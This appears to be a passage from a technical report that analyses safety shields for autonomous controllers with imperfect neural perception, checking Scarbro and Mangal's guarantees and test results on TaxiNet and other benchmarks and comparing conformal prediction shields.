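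Scarbro and Mangal measured this effect on TaxiNet by comparing the envelope with beliefs obtained by sampling. On average, the envelope's lowest score for an action was 0.048 below the lowest sampled score. Sampling can miss the worst beliefs, so the true loss is probably smaller. When the sampled error rates stayed fixed during each run, the difference was 0.063. It was larger because the envelope also protects against a dynamic nature, which can change the error rates during a run.

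### The guarantee and a missing condition

Let λ be the probability, over the random choice of labelled images, that all the intervals contain their true values. Scarbro and Mangal prove two results. If the intervals do contain the true values, any action the shield admits is in Ω(s) for the true state s with probability at least β, given the history. It follows, they argue, that if the run starts in C and every action comes from the shield, then

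Pr_data [ Pr(the run stays in C for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ ] ≥ λ.

The outer probability is over the data, and the inner one is over the run. With probability at most 1 − λ, the data are unrepresentative and the result gives no guarantee about the run.

The proof multiplies the bound βγ over the steps, which is valid only if a run that leaves C cannot return. The theorem does not state this condition. The score covers all runs with the same history, including those that have already left C. Suppose β = 0.9 and γ = 1, and 10% of runs leave C at the first step. The next action brings these runs back but takes another 10% of all runs out of C. It is right for 90% of runs, so it passes the test, but only 80% have stayed in C throughout, which is below the guaranteed 0.9² = 0.81.

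Without the condition, the argument proves only the weaker bound 1 − H(1 − βγ), which is zero for β = 0.95, γ = 1 and H = 20. If leaving C means a crash that ends the run, the condition holds and so does the theorem.

Even the stated bound falls quickly as the number of steps grows. Over 20 steps with γ = 1, it is 0.358 for β = 0.95 and 0.122 for β = 0.90. Certifying 90% safety over 20 steps would require β of about 0.995. On TaxiNet with β = 0.95, between 66% and 73% of simulated runs avoided failure, depending on how the error rates were chosen, so the bound holds there but is far from tight.

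The value of λ also depends on how the intervals were made. Scarbro and Mangal set the error level to 0.05 in their experiments but do not specify whether it applies to each interval or to all of them together. If it applies to each interval, the union bound over TaxiNet's 256 entries gives no guarantee. For two of their four test problems, the intervals come from an assumed noise level instead of labelled data, so λ has no statistical meaning there.

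### Four test problems

The four problems differ in how much one observation reveals about the state.

- TaxiNet has 16 states and 16 observations, and its error rates come from the real network.
- Obstacle is a 7 × 7 grid with 50 states but only three observations.
- CartPole, in which a cart must balance a pole, has 82 states and 82 observations from a network that Scarbro and Mangal trained.
- Refuel is a grid with a fuel tank. It has 344 states and 29 observations, none of which directly shows a collision or an empty tank.

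A neural network trained by reinforcement learning proposes each action. If the shield blocks it, the system picks one of the allowed actions at random. Runs last between 15 and 30 steps and end in failure, in a stuck state where the shield blocks every action, or in safe completion.

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields. "Envelope" is the one described above. "Sampled beliefs" replaces the envelope with 500 sampled beliefs. This is faster, but the sample may miss the worst belief, so the shield has no guarantee. "Single belief" treats the estimated error rates as exact. "Latest observation" does the same but has no memory. "Support" is the shield of Carr and colleagues, computed from the estimated error rates.

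The table gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck, or finished safely. Each run used error rates drawn at random from the intervals. The middle column uses the value of β that gave the fewest failures, and the last column uses the value that gave the most safe completions.

| Problem and shield | Fewest failures: failed / stuck / safe | Most completions: failed / stuck / safe |
|---|---|---|
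| TaxiNet, envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 |
| TaxiNet, sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 39 / 1 / 60 |
| TaxiNet, single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 36 / 1 / 63 |
| TaxiNet, latest observation | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 64 / 0 / 36 |
| TaxiNet, support | 9 / 91 / 0 | 9 / 91 / 0 |
| Obstacle, envelope | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | 20.5 / 48.5 / 31 |
| Obstacle, sampled beliefs | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 21.5 / 46 / 32.5 |
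| Obstacle, single belief | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 30 / 28 / 42 |
| Obstacle, latest observation | 1 / 99 / 0 | 12.5 / 78 / 9.5 |
| Obstacle, support | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 |
| CartPole, sampled beliefs | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 |
| CartPole, single belief | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| CartPole, latest observation | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
| CartPole, support | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 |
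| Refuel, sampled beliefs | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0.5 / 81 / 18.5 |
| Refuel, single belief | 0 / 84 / 16 | 0.5 / 37.5 / 62 |
| Refuel, latest observation | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 | 3 / 0 / 97 |

On TaxiNet, the envelope fails 10 percentage points less often than the single belief but gets stuck more often. A single belief with a lower β completes more runs. On Obstacle, the envelope cuts failures from 16% to 5.5% but gets stuck in four out of five runs. The support shield blocks almost every action on both problems because too many states remain possible.

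In CartPole, one observation nearly identifies the state, and all the shields that could run perform about equally well. In Refuel, the simplest shield completes 97% of runs and fails in 3%. Shields that track beliefs reduce failures to nearly zero but get stuck far more often.

The consequences of a stuck run depend on the system. A taxiing plane can stop or hand control back to the pilot, but a cart balancing a pole cannot just do nothing. The theorem assumes that the shield always admits at least one action, so it does not cover what happens after the shield has blocked them all.

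Each figure comes from 200 runs and has a margin of error of up to about seven points either way, so the difference between the envelope and sampled beliefs on TaxiNet could be due to chance. Scarbro and Mangal also chose the best β for each shield using the same runs they report, which makes all the results look slightly better than they would on new runs. They report no runs without a shield, so it is unclear how much any shield improves on the controller alone.

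A second set of runs used fixed error rates within the intervals, chosen by a search to make the controller fail as often as possible. With these rates, the envelope's lowest failure rate on TaxiNet rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but its stuck rate rose from 21.5% to 34.5%. The search tried about 100 candidates with five runs each, so other error rates within the intervals may cause more failures.

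The envelope was too slow for CartPole and Refuel, so the version with a guarantee ran only on models with at most 50 states. On TaxiNet, an envelope update took 83 milliseconds on average, compared with 21 milliseconds for sampled beliefs and 9 microseconds for a single belief. On Refuel, an update with sampled beliefs took 384 milliseconds. The support shield was also infeasible on Refuel because there were too many possible supports.

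### Prediction sets instead of error rates

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's answer into a set of answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. It chooses the size of the sets using labelled examples that the classifier did not see in training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to TaxiNet. Its shield allows an action only if the action is safe enough in every state of the predicted set.

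They also prove a bound on the risk over a whole run for an agent that sees the state. Their shield allows an action if some later behaviour keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a limited lookahead below a threshold ε. If the agent never gets stuck, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 18% for ε = 0.01 and 20 steps. Earlier shields compared each action with the safest one available, which gives no such bound because even the safest action may be dangerous.

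With a learned sensor, the 95% guarantee is an average over all observations, so it may not hold for the observations after which the robot acts. Suppose the two-door sensor has accuracy 0.8. A conformal method can return both doors for three quarters of observations and only the indicated door for the rest. The set then contains the safe door with probability 0.75 + 0.25 · 0.8 = 0.95. The shield blocks both doors when the set contains both, so the robot opens a door only in the remaining quarter of cases, and that door is safe with probability 0.8.

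The method also needs the calibration images and later images to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. The shield can break this condition because it changes the agent's actions and therefore the states the camera records.

Scarbro and Mangal compared the two designs on TaxiNet using simulated images, with the same conditions for calibration and use. At its strictest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. At its loosest setting, it never got stuck but failed in 75%. The envelope shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%, and the single-belief shield failed in 47% and got stuck in 15%. The belief shields can combine several observations, while the conformal shield judges each image alone. The reported error margins for the belief shields match 100 runs each instead of the stated 200, so their figures are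 less certain than the conformal shield's.

### When the error rates change

The main advantage of estimating error rates separately for each state is that a new controller takes the plane to different positions but doesn't change the network's error rate at a given position. If a state covers a range of positions, however, the controller can still influence the error rate within it. Suppose the network errs on 2% of images in one half of that range and on 30% in the other. A sample of 1,000 images split evenly between the halves gives an interval of roughly 14% to 18%, but a controller that keeps the plane in the difficult half faces an error rate of 30%.

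Changes in weather or in the camera alter the error rates themselves. The intervals account for sampling error, assuming the images come from the same conditions as the later runs. For example, they don't cover snow if all the images show dry tarmac. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate confusion matrix for each environment condition, because a single matrix for all conditions gives overly imprecise results. In this report's terms, the separate matrices form a finite set of models, and the uncertainty is static if the condition lasts for the whole run.

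An engineer can also compute how far the error rates may drift before a fixed controller misses its threshold, as in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. Someone still has to detect when the camera's error rates have drifted that far.

Errors in successive images are often correlated because the light and the view barely change. If glare makes the two-door sensor repeat its first reading, three readings give no more information than one, and majority voting succeeds with probability 0.7 instead of 0.784 under the worst-case error rate of 0.3. A model with dynamic uncertainty covers some correlation because it lets the error rate depend on the history. Its guarantee holds as long as the error rate given that history stays inside [0.1, 0.3]. After a wrong reading caused by glare, the next one may be wrong with probability close to one, and then the guarantee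 no longer applies.

Correlation affects the labelled data too. If 100 images come from ten drives and the images within a drive are nearly identical, they provide about as much information as ten independent images. If all of them are classified correctly, we can conclude only that the error rate is below 26%, compared with 3% for 100 independent images. TaxiNet's 11,108 images may also be equivalent to fewer independent samples.

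All these methods need data in which every image is labelled with its true state, and a person must define those states. Păsăreanu and colleagues divide 16 metres of taxiway into five classes, and the CartPole model divides each of four continuous quantities into three ranges. Scarbro and Mangal prove their guarantee only for such finite models. They suggest accounting for the discretization error by reducing γ, but leave this for later work. If each step had an error of 0.01, γ would fall from 1 to 0.99, and the certified safety over 20 steps with β = 0.95 would fall from 0.358 to 0.293.
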